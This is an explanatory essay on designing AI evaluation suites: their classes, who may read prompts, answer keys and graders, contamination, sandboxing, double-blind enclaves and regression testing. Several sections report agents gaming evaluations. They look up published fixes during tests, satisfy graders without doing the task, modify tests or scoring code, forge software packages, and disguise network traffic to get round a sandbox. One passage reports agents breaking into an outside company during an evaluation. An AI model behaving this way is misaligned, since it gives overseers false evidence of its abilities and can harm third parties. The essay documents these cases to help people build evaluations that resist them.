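# Classifying AI evaluation suites by purpose and by who may read them

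## What an evaluation suite contains and how the five classes differ

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and scoring the output with a fixed procedure. Companies use evaluations to decide whether a new version is fit for customers, researchers use them to compare models, and governments use them to judge, for example, whether a model could help with a cyberattack. A single test rarely settles such questions, so evaluators use suites. An evaluation suite is a set of test items, with their answer keys, graders and running instructions, used to answer one question about a system.

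Most developers need several suites because one set of tests cannot serve both of their main needs for long. Engineers need tests they can read and rerun all day to check whether a recent change broke something, and tests nobody on the team has seen to find out how the system handles unfamiliar cases. The suites in common use fall roughly into five classes: public regression, held-out, red-team, discovered-failure and human-judged. These classes differ in purpose and in visibility, meaning who may read which parts of a suite, and when.

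### The parts of a suite

A shop might use a customer-service agent to handle refunds. An agent here is a language model that can call software tools, such as the shop's order database, and act on what they return. In one test item, modelled on an example in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an angry customer wants money back for an $80 kettle that arrived broken. The shop lets the agent refund up to $100 after it has verified the customer's identity. A second language model plays the customer, since each customer message depends on the agent's previous reply.

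The item consists of the opening complaint, instructions for the simulated customer, a copy of the database in a known state, and an answer key, which gives the correct final state of the database, with the ticket resolved and an $80 refund processed. Graders, which can be programs, models or people, then score the result. Here, one program compares the final database with the key, and another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and paid out no more than $100. A language model with a written rubric reads the conversation and judges whether the agent showed some empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the shop's actual policy. Programs cost little to run and give repeatable results, but they fail valid answers that their programmers did not foresee. Models can grade free text, but their verdicts vary between runs and need checking against human ones. People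 are slow and expensive.

The eval runner (Anthropic calls it an evaluation harness) is the software that presents the items, collects the outputs and calls the graders. Its access rights are separate from the agent's, so it can hold an answer key that the agent cannot open. It should record the final state of the database as well as the conversation, because an agent can write "your refund is on its way" when no refund exists, and a grader that read only the conversation would pass that response.

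Answer keys can be wrong too. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while solving a flight-booking item in τ2-bench, a public suite for service agents. The loophole gave the customer a better result than the expected one, but the grader marked it as a failure. Anthropic therefore recommends items on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, each with a reference solution shown to pass every grader. It also recommends testing cases where the agent should not act, because an agent that pays every refund claim would get full marks on a suite containing only honest claims.

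Last comes the rule that turns many results into one number, which matters more than it looks. Model outputs vary, so evaluators run each item several times. Suppose the agent passes one item in 90% of attempts and another in 50%. If $p$ is the pass rate on an item and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the chance that all $k$ succeed is

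$$\text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

Averaged over the two items, the same agent has a plain pass rate of 70%, a pass@3 of about 94% and a pass^3 of about 43%. The 94% may be the relevant figure for a coding assistant whose user can throw away bad attempts. A refund agent gets one attempt per customer and must be right every time, so pass^3 is closer to what the shop cares about.

### Three routes to overfitting

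Overfitting to a suite means raising the score on it by more than the underlying ability improves. If the refund agent improves from 70% to 90% on the suite but only from 70% to 75% on fresh requests of the same kind, 15 of the 20 points are overfitting. Statisticians usually use the word only for a model that fits its training data too closely. The wider sense is useful here because a score can diverge from ability in three different ways, and a defence against one may not prevent the others.

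Contamination occurs when test items, or close copies of them, enter a model's training data. If the shop posts its refund items on a public code site, the next model may memorize them. Truong, Wang and colleagues cite an early case in their preprint *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces but none out of ten recent ones. Twenty problems are a tiny sample, but both sets came from the easiest problems on the site, so a difference in difficulty is a poor explanation for a gap that wide. Unpublished items can leak too, because anyone who tests a commercial model over the internet has to send the full text of each item, which the provider may log.

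A model can also read the answers during the test, for example if the refund agent has access to the folder with the answer keys. At the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Hamin and Edelman searched the records of past evaluations for such cases and published the results in late 2025. Some agents had looked up published solutions to hacking challenges. Others, asked to repair a piece of software, had fetched a newer version of it. Such lookups produced successful solutions in at least 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, a suite of hacking challenges, and at least 0.1% for SWE-bench Verified, a suite of software repairs. Hamin and Edelman call this "solution contamination", a confusing term because nothing has entered any training data.

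Hamin and Edelman separately count "grader gaming", in which the agent satisfies the automatic check without doing the task. It accounted for at least 4.8% of the logs on an internal CAISI suite about software vulnerabilities. Grader gaming does the same harm to the score as reading an answer, and it also happens during the run. All these rates are lower bounds from older models, and Hamin and Edelman expect better problem-solvers to find new ways to cheat.

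Adaptive reuse is the hardest of the three to notice, because it can happen without any item leaking. Developers try a change, keep it if the score rises, and repeat. Suppose the shop's engineers write twenty versions of the agent's instructions and ship the best scorer. Even if all twenty are equally good, one will score highest by luck, and its score will overstate how good it is. Truong and colleagues relay a report that Meta tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous answers, and published only the strongest result. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a questionnaire from Meta for documenting evaluations, asks evaluators how often they refresh their private tests, because repeated submissions let developers optimise indirectly against items they have never read. How quickly reuse distorts scores is a statistical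 question that belongs with held-out suites.

### The five classes

| Class | Question | Where the items come from | Who may read the items | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public regression | Did a change break something that worked? | Tasks the system already passes; published benchmarks | Everyone, including the model | People take a high score for general ability when the model may have memorised the items |
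| Held-out | How well does the system do on unseen items? | New items, or part of a larger set that evaluators put aside | The eval runner and a few reviewers | Leaks and repeated use inflate the score while the suite still looks fresh |
| Red-team | Can someone make the system misbehave? | People or programs that attack the system | The red team and reviewers; developers see the attacks they have to fix | People take a failure to find an attack for proof that none exists |
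| Discovered-failure | Does a known failure still happen? | Incidents, complaints, bug reports, earlier tests | Developers for the original cases; reviewers alone for hidden variants | The suite covers only failures that someone noticed and recorded |
| Human-judged | Is the output good in ways that no automatic grader can reliably check? | Open-ended tasks, often taken from real requests | The judges, who should not know which system wrote what | Judges' tastes and disagreements end up in the score as quality |

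A reviewer is someone allowed to read hidden items and results to check the suite or approve a release. The visibility column shows the usual access for each class. The rules for enforcing that access need a separate discussion.

A high pass rate means different things for different classes of suite. Anthropic recommends keeping regression suites near a 100% pass rate, so that any drop is a warning. When many models score near 100% on a suite for measuring progress, the suite is saturated and can no longer distinguish the best models. Its items are still sound and can be reused in the regression suite.

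Discovered-failure suites are biased toward failures that people notice and report. *The Eval Set Is a Lagging Indicator* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, points out that a production failure has to happen, be noticed and seem important enough to write up before it becomes a test. This claim is argued rather than measured, but it is hard to fault. In the shop, customers complain far more often about getting too little money than too much, so a suite built from complaints will have few tests for overpayments.

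NIST's AITE programme is an example of the held-out row. It launched in July 2026 and tests models on data their developers cannot access, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

No standard appears to define these five classes. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, separates automated evaluations from red-team testing, agent evaluations, propensity evaluations (how a model tends to behave) and studies of how much a model helps its users. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft whose comment period closed on October 6, describes a four-stage method for designing one's own assessment but does not catalogue suites. A separate NIST text on AI testing, which may later become a formal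 standard, was still an outline in August. The AI Alliance, an industry and research group, has drafted a taxonomy of evaluations by subject matter (reading comprehension, mathematics, code) and notes that no standard taxonomy exists. The five classes group things evaluators already do, and another author could reasonably group them differently.

### Four labels instead of one class

The five class names describe different kinds of properties. "Regression" describes an item's purpose, "held-out" its visibility, "discovered-failure" its origin, and "human-judged" how it is graded. "Red-team" describes both an origin (attackers wrote the item) and a purpose (measuring resistance to them). An item can therefore belong to several classes, and a team that files each item under exactly one will argue about where items belong.

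A simpler approach is to record purpose, origin, visibility and grading as separate labels on every item. Suppose that in March a customer got $400 from the shop's refund agent by splitting one claim into five $80 claims, each below the limit. The suite might then contain the following items.

| Item | Purpose | Origin | Visibility | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken kettle, honest claim | Regression | Written by staff | Everyone | Program |
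| The split claim from March | Regression | Discovered failure | Developers | Program |
| A split claim for furniture, in other words and with other amounts | Progress on unseen items | Discovered failure, rewritten | Reviewers only | Program |
| Customer poses as the shop's manager | Resistance to attack | Red team | Red team and reviewers | Program and model |
| Bereaved customer asks for a refund after the deadline | Progress on unseen items | Support records | Reviewers and judges | People |

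The furniture case is a sibling item, which is a new item that tests the same weakness as a known one with different wording, data or setting. If the agent now passes the March item but fails its sibling, the engineers have fixed the March case without fixing the underlying weakness. Giving both items the same class name would hide this comparison, because they come from the same failure and differ mainly in who may read them.

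Separate labels also make changes easier to follow. Anthropic describes how items that an agent once struggled with "graduate" into the regression suite when the agent passes them reliably; only the purpose label changes. Visibility can widen at any time but can't be confidently narrowed again, since nobody can check who kept a copy. Scores from a new grader can't be compared with older scores unless someone regrades the old outputs, which is why NAAIMES requires the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders whenever evaluators compare models or versions.

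Eval Factsheets, by Bordes and colleagues, is the closest published equivalent of such a record. It has 27 questions for whoever builds an evaluation, under five headings: context (who made it, when and why), scope (what it measures), structure (the data), method (how it runs) and alignment (whether the results are reliable and valid). Three of the four labels have a fairly clear counterpart. The purpose field distinguishes development, selection between models, deployment and research. This is coarser than a release team needs, since a regression check and a progress measurement could both go under "development". The field for data sources includes real-world deployment data but does not separate observed failures from ordinary traffic. The judge field covers grading well, with options for people, programs and models.

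Visibility fits the form worst. The "model access" field records how much of the model the evaluator can get at (outputs alone, or the internals too), not who can read the test. Information about visibility is scattered across the entries on data splits, held-out sets and known limitations. In the sample card for ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, the held-out entry records 100,000 test images whose labels stay on a server. The card for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, lists the public availability of the test cases under limitations. A team that adopts the form should add a field for who may read the prompts, the keys and the graders, and from what date.

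### Hiding the content and publishing the design

The ImageNet card shows that visibility can differ between parts of one suite. Truong and colleagues propose, more generally, hiding a benchmark's content and publishing its design. The content consists of the prompts, the answer keys, the rule for matching outputs to keys, and the procedure for combining item scores into a total. The design consists of the construct, meaning the ability that the score is supposed to reflect, and the evidence that the score does reflect it. Under this proposal, the shop would announce that its refund suite measures whether the agent applies the refund policy correctly, and would publish a study of whether suite scores predict wrong refunds in actual service. It would keep the test items, such as the kettle and the furniture, private.

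They follow the example of the SAT, the American college admission test. The College Board keeps live questions secret but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Stanford's HELM publishes nearly everything, so anyone can check it and train models on it. Scale AI keeps the datasets of its SEAL leaderboards private, which protects the scores. But it also supplies training data to AI developers, and the secrecy does little to make the scores credible because outsiders cannot check whether that data overlaps with the tests.

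The argument for hiding content also draws on economic theory. In one model that Truong and colleagues review, an employer who conceals how much weight each performance measure carries can get workers to spread their effort instead of chasing a single measure. But they also report that concealing a classification rule can make it *less* accurate when its designer misjudges what people believe about it. These models are about workers and applicants. Applying them to AI developers is a sensible analogy, but contamination is a stronger reason for secrecy.

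The proposal is unclear about scoring. Truong and colleagues list the decision rule and the aggregation procedure as content to hide, but elsewhere they count "scoring criteria" among the things to make public. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, asks evaluators to explain how they calculate a measure. That seems right, at least for the aggregation rule, because the refund agent scores 94% under pass@3 but 43% under pass^3.

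Scoring rules can be partly public. The shop can publish that every grader must pass, that each item gets three attempts and how the total is calculated, and hide whatever would give away an answer, such as the expected amounts. It can also hide some individual checks. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests adding scoring checks that the agent does not know about, and sharing records from a representative subset of tasks while holding out the rest. None of this applies to public regression suites, whose content is deliberately open. Their openness does no harm as long as nobody offers the score as evidence about unseen cases.

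## Deciding and enforcing who may read each part of a suite

Publishing a suite's design and hiding its content is a good starting rule, but some parts don't fit clearly into either category. A transcript, the full record of a run, contains the prompt word for word. If the shop restricts access to its hidden refund requests but posts the transcripts in the engineers' chat channel, the engineers can read the requests it meant to hide from them.

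It is safer to decide who may read each part separately. For each part, the table below lists the classes of suite in which each party may read it. "Discovered" covers only the original failures, since hidden siblings follow the held-out rules. In a human-judged suite, the answer key is the rubric plus any reference answers, and the judges' instructions replace the grader code. The judges read the prompts, outputs and rubric, but not the names of the systems.

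| Part | Model under test | Developers and training pipeline | Eval runner | Reviewers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | All five, during the run | Public regression, discovered; successful red-team attacks | All five | All five | Public regression |
| Answer keys | None during a run | Public regression, discovered | All five | All five | Public regression |
| Grader code | None during a run | Public regression, discovered | All five | All five | Public regression |
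| Pass thresholds | None during a run | All five, before the run | Not needed | All five | All five, with the results at the latest |
| Transcripts | None from earlier runs | Public regression, discovered; successful red-team attacks | Writes all five | All five | Public regression; from the others, a sample whose items then retire |
| Per-item results | None | Public regression, discovered; successful red-team attacks | Writes all five | All five | Public regression |
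| Total scores | None | All five; held-out and human-judged only at planned times | Writes all five | All five | All five, for released systems |
| Design document | None during a run | All five | Not needed | All five | All five, with red-team methods cut where they would help an attacker |

The model has no access to answer keys or graders during a run, even for public regression suites, whose keys anyone may read at other times. If it did, a regression suite for refunds, for example, would no longer show whether refunds still work.

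Developers often ask for the grader of a hidden suite, which is almost as useful to them as the answer key. A developer with the grading model could generate thousands of answers and train on the ones it scores well. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that MLCommons, an industry consortium, gave the models it tested on its safety benchmark AILuminate no access to the model that graded them.

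The table makes pass thresholds readable, whereas Truong and colleagues would hide the decision rule. Knowing that the threshold is 85% doesn't reveal any refund amount. Announcing it before the run also stops a release team that scores 83% from claiming afterward that the threshold was always 80%.

A transcript from a held-out test reveals the item, and even a list of passes and failures leaks some information if developers consult it often enough. Engineers reasonably object that they can't fix failures they aren't shown, so a reviewer can describe the weakness in general terms (the agent loses track of the total when a customer splits a claim) or write a similar item for them and keep the original hidden.

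Developers and the training pipeline share a column because text that developers can read tends to end up in training data. The organization should still decide separately whether each gets access. An engineer needs to read a successful attack to block it, but if the same text goes into the training set, a later pass on that item gives little evidence of how the model handles similar attacks.

Reviewers can read everything, so the choice of reviewers matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, uses the term "clean team" for people who have access to confidential information but are insulated from their organisation's competitive decisions. The shop could appoint two reviewers who don't build the agent and aren't responsible for its launch date.

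### Hidden prompts and hosted models

A model has to read a question to answer it, so a hidden item stays unseen only until its first run. What happens to the item after that depends on whose computers run the model.

Answering a question does not change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. If evaluators download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, the test items are no more likely to end up in training data than before. With a proprietary model, the prompts usually go to the owner's servers. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Double Blind Evals* that contracts and no-logging arrangements have long kept such prompts confidential. But both depend on trust, and neither rules out an accidental leak into a later training run.

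So whether an item is still fresh depends on whose model is being tested. Once the shop has sent a refund request to one company's model, that request is suspect as a test of the company's next model but still good for testing a rival's. The visibility label should list every outside service that has received the item, with dates.

### Keeping keys and graders out of the model's reach

Enforcement begins with storage. Ahamie's *Define a hidden-golden eval partition*, part of the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, describes one setup ("golden" is jargon for a test item with a trusted answer). The team stores observable and hidden items in separate areas, each with its own access role. The agent may read the observable area, but only the eval runner, the process that hosts the evaluation, may read the hidden one. No tool in the agent's catalogue may use the runner's role, because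 an agent that can't read the hidden items itself could otherwise ask a tool to fetch them. A diagnostic command warns if it detects shared roles.

Ahamie recommends putting production users' reports in the hidden area and synthetic edge cases in the observable one. This makes sense because the partition shuts out the agent but does not determine what its engineers may read. The shop's engineers, for example, need the report of the $400 split claim to fix the bug. A team that also wants to hide items from its engineers needs another role that the engineers do not hold.

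*Open Security Benchmark* (Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg, 2026) describes a framework for testing security agents that has a similar boundary. The agent gets a question and a frozen copy of a synthetic company's security data, and only the scorer can read the reference answer. In one version of the test, the agent never sees the underlying database and instead sends requests to simulated vendor services. The system records every request as evidence for the scorer.

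Engelberg and colleagues plan for three visibility classes. The open class serves public comparison, much like a public regression suite. The private class keeps tasks and graders inside a customer's own systems, as a company would when building its own held-out suite. The gated class withholds the reference answers to protect a leaderboard, but this protection is limited because developers who can read the questions can work out the answers themselves and train on them. The open and private classes were in use when Engelberg and colleagues wrote, but the gated leaderboard was still planned.

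Graders need protection from tampering as well as from reading. The original software for SWE-Bench Pro, a public suite of repairs to real software projects, ran the grader inside the sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that the agent had just used. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) showed that a scripted agent could get full marks without repairing anything, by replacing the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED". Hamin and Edelman report that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had earlier seen some real models modify tests or scoring code. Dan and colleagues now copy the agent's changes into a fresh environment and grade them there.

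### Network access and answers read during the test

Coding suites built from public projects have a special weakness, because the correct fix for every bug is already on the web. Press reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 14% lower on a coding benchmark without internet access are based on *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by Jain from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell by 14.1 percentage points, from 87.1% to 73.0%, which is a drop of about 16% rather than 14%. The reports also mention only internet access, but Jain removed both the open web and the project's version history, a log of code changes that in these environments included the later fix. The study does not give the effect of removing the web alone.

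Jain's team also had an AI auditor read 731 runs of the model. The auditor found that the model looked up the published fix on the web in 57% of the runs and retrieved it from the version history in 9%. The model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

Retrieved fixes account for 63% of the passes, or about 55 of the original 87 points, yet the score fell by only 14 points. If the other tasks came out the same way in both conditions, the model still passed about three quarters of the tasks on which it had looked up the answer, so it would be wrong to dismiss all of those passes. Dan and colleagues found a similar proportion. A frontier model had copied the published fix on 351 solved tasks, and it still solved 237 of them (68%) after they blocked GitHub, the site that hosts most of the code. The models may have passed some of these tasks from memory, because the fixes are older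 than the models.

Cursor sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, but that model's score fell further, by 20.7 points, which makes the study look less self-serving. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Jain concludes that newer models cheat far more, but the GPT models showed no such escalation, so I would not rely on that trend.

Dan and colleagues tested the newer Claude Opus 5 with the network open, using revised tasks and a different setup, and only 32 of 642 runs contacted any code host. Prompts also matter, since Jain saw more attempts when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping.

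In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), DeepSeek and Qwen models with network access fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 runs, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445. The researchers had relied on the prompt to keep agents offline, but then blocked the network and discarded every pass rate from the connected runs.

An allow list is safer than a block list, which covers only the sites that someone thought of. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety blocks five GitHub addresses and warns that stronger models may find other ways to game the test. One agent in Jain's study found a mirror page with the hidden tests and the reference fix. Jain's allow list permits only software package registries, and Dan and colleagues permit only the connection to the model. When an agent running Google's Gemini disguised a package request as traffic to the model, their sandbox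 still refused it.

Some tests need web access because the task includes searching. The refund agent needs little besides the order database, so its allow list can be very short.

A weak barrier can also harm outsiders. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July.

### Clean environments

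Agents also find answers in material left over from earlier work. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model in training whose SWE-Bench Pro score rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. No other benchmark showed a similar jump, which made the developers suspicious, and they discovered that the model had been finding reference solutions in the version history.

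Dan and colleagues remove the history from the environment. CAIS moves the history to a hidden folder in the agent's own container and restores it for grading. This is riskier because an agent with a command line can search for hidden folders.

Runs can contaminate one another too. In an audit of an earlier version of *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write software documentation, agents in 6% of runs had copied other agents' earlier work because they shared a host. Each run now gets a fresh environment. The shop should likewise restore its order database before every attempt, or the refund will already be paid when an agent attempts the kettle claim a second time.

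Grading in a fresh environment also helps detect forged software packages. When Dan and colleagues closed the network, some agents that could not download a package forged one outside the code they were supposed to submit. The forgeries passed in the agent's sandbox but failed in the clean copy used for grading. A forgery inside the submitted code would still be present in the clean copy, so Dan and colleagues check submissions for those separately.

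### Training data and marker strings

None of this removes answers that a model learned in training. Developers can filter training data by searching for documents that share long runs of words with test items, but this misses paraphrases and translations. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of 31 models, so either the filters miss test items or some developers don't use them.

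Developers can't search their training data for items from a hidden suite, because they don't have the text of those items. Evaluators can instead put one long random marker string, often called a canary string, in every file of the suite and tell developers what it is. Developers can then discard any document that contains the string without seeing the items.

Evaluators can also use the string to detect a leak, by giving the model the first half and asking for the rest. A long random string is too hard to guess, so a correct completion shows that some text containing it was in the training data. That text might be a web page that only mentions the string, so it is useful to keep a second, unpublished string for this check. A failed completion is weak evidence that nothing leaked, because the model may have learned the items without memorising the string, and people who copy a question into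 a forum rarely copy the file header with it.

Marker strings in file headers do not appear in the logs of a hosted model, because the runner sends only the prompt. Adding the string to each prompt would let the provider filter its logs, but it could also signal to the model that it is being tested, which might change its behavior.

### Access logs and transcripts

The storage system should log who opened which hidden file and when. In the shop, only the eval runner and the two reviewers should appear in those logs. If an engineer appears in them, the items that engineer opened are no longer held out, whatever the reason for opening them.

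Transcripts record what the agent did, and Hamin and Edelman recommend reviewing them for each new model as well as for each new benchmark. On Cybench, their search found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a challenge with an answer from the internet and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. It found none among the nine other models they list, so a team that checked the benchmark only once, with one of those nine, would have missed the problem.

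### The double-blind pilot

Everything so far assumes that the evaluators control the computer. With a proprietary model they usually don't, and the owner will rarely hand over the weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot, announced by Google DeepMind in August 2026, in which neither side had to show its secrets to the other. AVERI, an institute for AI evaluation, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

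The pilot relied on a secure enclave, a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. The enclave also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Outsiders can compare this fingerprint with that of the software they expect. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied PySyft, the software that coordinates the two parties. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

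1. The model's owner prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One party rents and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off, but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party requests the signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the benchmark to develop against.
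5. Each party uploads its private material and code, and may black out the secret passages of the code.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. Software checks that the blacked-out passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whichever party they agreed on.

AVERI went first. It used prompts that MLCommons had held in reserve and never run on any model, and its staff decrypted and assessed the outputs. The Singapore institute then used its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses.

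The pilot shows that the procedure can run from end to end with material that both sides want to protect. An earlier trial, run in 2024 by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. The computing overhead is less than 5%, which is not a great obstacle. Legal agreements and code review take more effort.

The secrecy is less certain, because the pilot did not fully follow the design. Google's code relied on proprietary components that were too much work to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's own services sign and verify the report that contains the fingerprint. Trask and colleagues acknowledge all these limitations.

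These gaps matter more because the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model and had to be kept from seeing the prompts. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude. The evaluators got much better protection than an ordinary call to a hosted model offers, but they still had to trust Google to some extent.

Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot gives no evidence on whether secrecy changed the results. Their procedure also includes no check that the uploaded weights are the ones customers use. Flash Lite ran on a single graphics processor, but the largest models need many connected machines, a setup they leave to future work.

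### A trusted intermediary instead

NIST's AITE programme handles the same conflict with an older method, using a neutral party to run the tests. In its road map, NIST (2026) invites data providers to submit unpublished datasets with a task, and developers to submit models. NIST then tests the models in a closed environment. Both sides have to trust NIST, but nobody has to review blacked-out code.

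The first three tests cover controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), with 641 trials; curating human genome variants, with 10,000; and recognising public-safety events in images, with 3,000. NIST already publishes the design of each test, through test plans linked from its *AITE Overview*, but keeps the data closed. It also says it will post results for every submitted system under the name of the organisation that submitted it, so a developer that entered 27 versions could not reveal only the best one's results.

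AITE launched with results from only one model, listed in the overview as "Example Model 1", and the road map allows only a very limited number of further tests and models in the first phase. An intermediary also works only where both sides trust it. A US hospital and a US developer might both accept NIST, but a foreign government's safety institute might not want to give its most sensitive prompts to an American agency. The enclave is more promising for such an evaluator, provided that someone other than the model's owner runs the cloud.

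## Public regression suites: catching what a change has broken

Public regression suites don't need this secrecy, because their purpose is to show engineers quickly what they have broken. Suppose the shop's engineers shorten the refund agent's instructions to make its replies brisker. The replies get better, but the agent now sometimes skips the identity check. Language models are prone to side effects like this because no separate piece of code handles the identity check, so engineers can't leave it alone while they change something else. They have to test it again to find out whether it still works.

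Anthropic distinguishes such regression evals from capability evals, which measure what the agent can do well and should start with a low pass rate so that the team has something to improve. One item can't serve both purposes at once, because a failure is worth investigating as a possible regression only if the agent normally passes the item, say in 99.5% of attempts. If it passes in only 40% of attempts, failure is the most likely result and doesn't indicate that a recent change did any harm.

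### Why engineers should be able to read the tests

A total score shows an engineer that something broke, but not what. If the engineer can also read the failed item, they can load the same database, run the same conversation and find the step where the agent went wrong.

Readers can also dispute the grader, often correctly. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance, so nobody could reproduce their results exactly. After bug fixes, and with a less restrictive scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent), the score rose to 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the rise came from the scaffold.

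METR found a similar problem in its own tests. The instructions for several tasks were to reach a certain score, but the grader required the agent to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions were graded lower than models that ignored them.

### Choosing the items

The best candidates for a regression suite are tasks the agent already does reliably. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks, taken from real failures and the checks developers already make by hand before each release.

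The team should run each candidate item many times on the current version before adding it to the suite. An agent that fails an item 14% of the time still has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing it twenty times in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the team needs about 300 passes without a failure. Few teams will do that for a new item, but a nightly suite will reach 300 runs of each item within a year.

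Besides confirming that each item's reference solution passes, the team should check that an empty submission fails, as Dan and colleagues did for every task when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro. This check is useful for the shop too, because when the correct response to a dishonest claim is to pay nothing, an agent that does nothing leaves the database in the correct state. The grader for such an item must therefore also check that the agent answered the customer and gave a reason.

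The suite should cover every capability the agent depends on. The shop can list these capabilities (checking identity, looking up an order, applying the $100 limit, handing a case to a person) and note which items test each one. The list usually shows uneven coverage, such as thirty tests of honest claims and none of handing a case to a person.

### Deciding which tests deserve a place

A suite that only grows becomes slow and expensive. *Who Belongs in the Eval Set?* (Sahu, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Microsoft is tackling this for agents that customers build on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Every new customer brings a set of tests, and Microsoft can't run them all before each release. Each test needs a prepared account, simulated connections to outside services and invented data, and people have to investigate every failure.

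The pipeline first works out which of about 30 capabilities an incoming test exercises. Where the agent's specification settles the matter, as with the sign-in method, a program looks it up and records a confidence of 1. For everything else a language model judges the test several times. The majority vote decides, and the average of the model's probability estimates becomes the confidence. A fixed set of rules then compares the test with the existing suite:

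1. If the wording nearly copies an existing test, the pipeline rejects it.
2. If it adds no capability, no clearly better test of a capability and no new combination, the pipeline rejects it as redundant.
3. If it covers a capability that no existing test covers well, the pipeline admits it.
4. If it beats an existing test, it can replace that test, provided that it covers everything the old one covered and that enough other tests remain for each capability.
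5. If the pipeline would admit it on weak evidence, or only because it combines capabilities in a new way, a person decides.

The software only suggests removals, and a person confirms them. This is a good rule for any team, because a test that hasn't failed for a year may still be the only one that covers the identity check.

The scoring is less convincing. It should measure how thoroughly a test exercises a capability, but it uses the classifier's confidence that the test exercises the capability at all. A request for "a bulleted list" would therefore score highly for formatting, which it obviously involves but barely tests. Every capability that comes from the specification also gets a score of 1, so no test of the sign-in method can score higher than another.

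The paper's worked example also breaks the paper's rules. Sahu and colleagues admit a test as new competent coverage of structured output, although it scores 0.45 and competent coverage requires 0.50. Under the written rules, it would instead count as beating the best existing test, which scores 0.30, because it exceeds that score by more than the required margin of 0.05. The pipeline would then replace the old test or keep both. The safeguard against weak evidence doesn't help, because it uses the test's highest score on any capability. Here that is the 1 for the sign-in method, which is unrelated to the reason the pipeline admitted the test.

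Sahu and colleagues propose to evaluate the pipeline by comparing its labels and decisions with those of human reviewers, but report no results. Nobody outside Microsoft can therefore tell whether the smaller suite catches as many regressions as the full one. Running both on old versions with known bugs would be one way to find out. A small team can still use the list of capabilities and the rule about deletions without building the software.

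### Keeping the runner fixed

A drop in the score is evidence about the agent only if nothing else changed. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a public suite of software repair tasks, by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Dan and colleagues found smaller effects when they ran three newer models in three scaffolds each on 642 coding tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three, which fits Epoch AI's remark that scaffolds matter more for weaker models.

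Evaluators who compare models often use one scaffold for all of them, as CAIS does on SWE-Bench Pro. But the shop's scaffold is part of its product, so the suite should test any new scaffold. The time limits, spending limit, simulated customer and grader belong to the runner and must stay the same.

Spending limits can affect scores even more than scaffolds do. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the suite, reports two sets of results on the same 731 public tasks. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of them in one set and 25.9% in the other, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 17.6%. The only difference the paper describes is a $2 spending limit in the lower-scoring runs, which also reversed the order of the two models.

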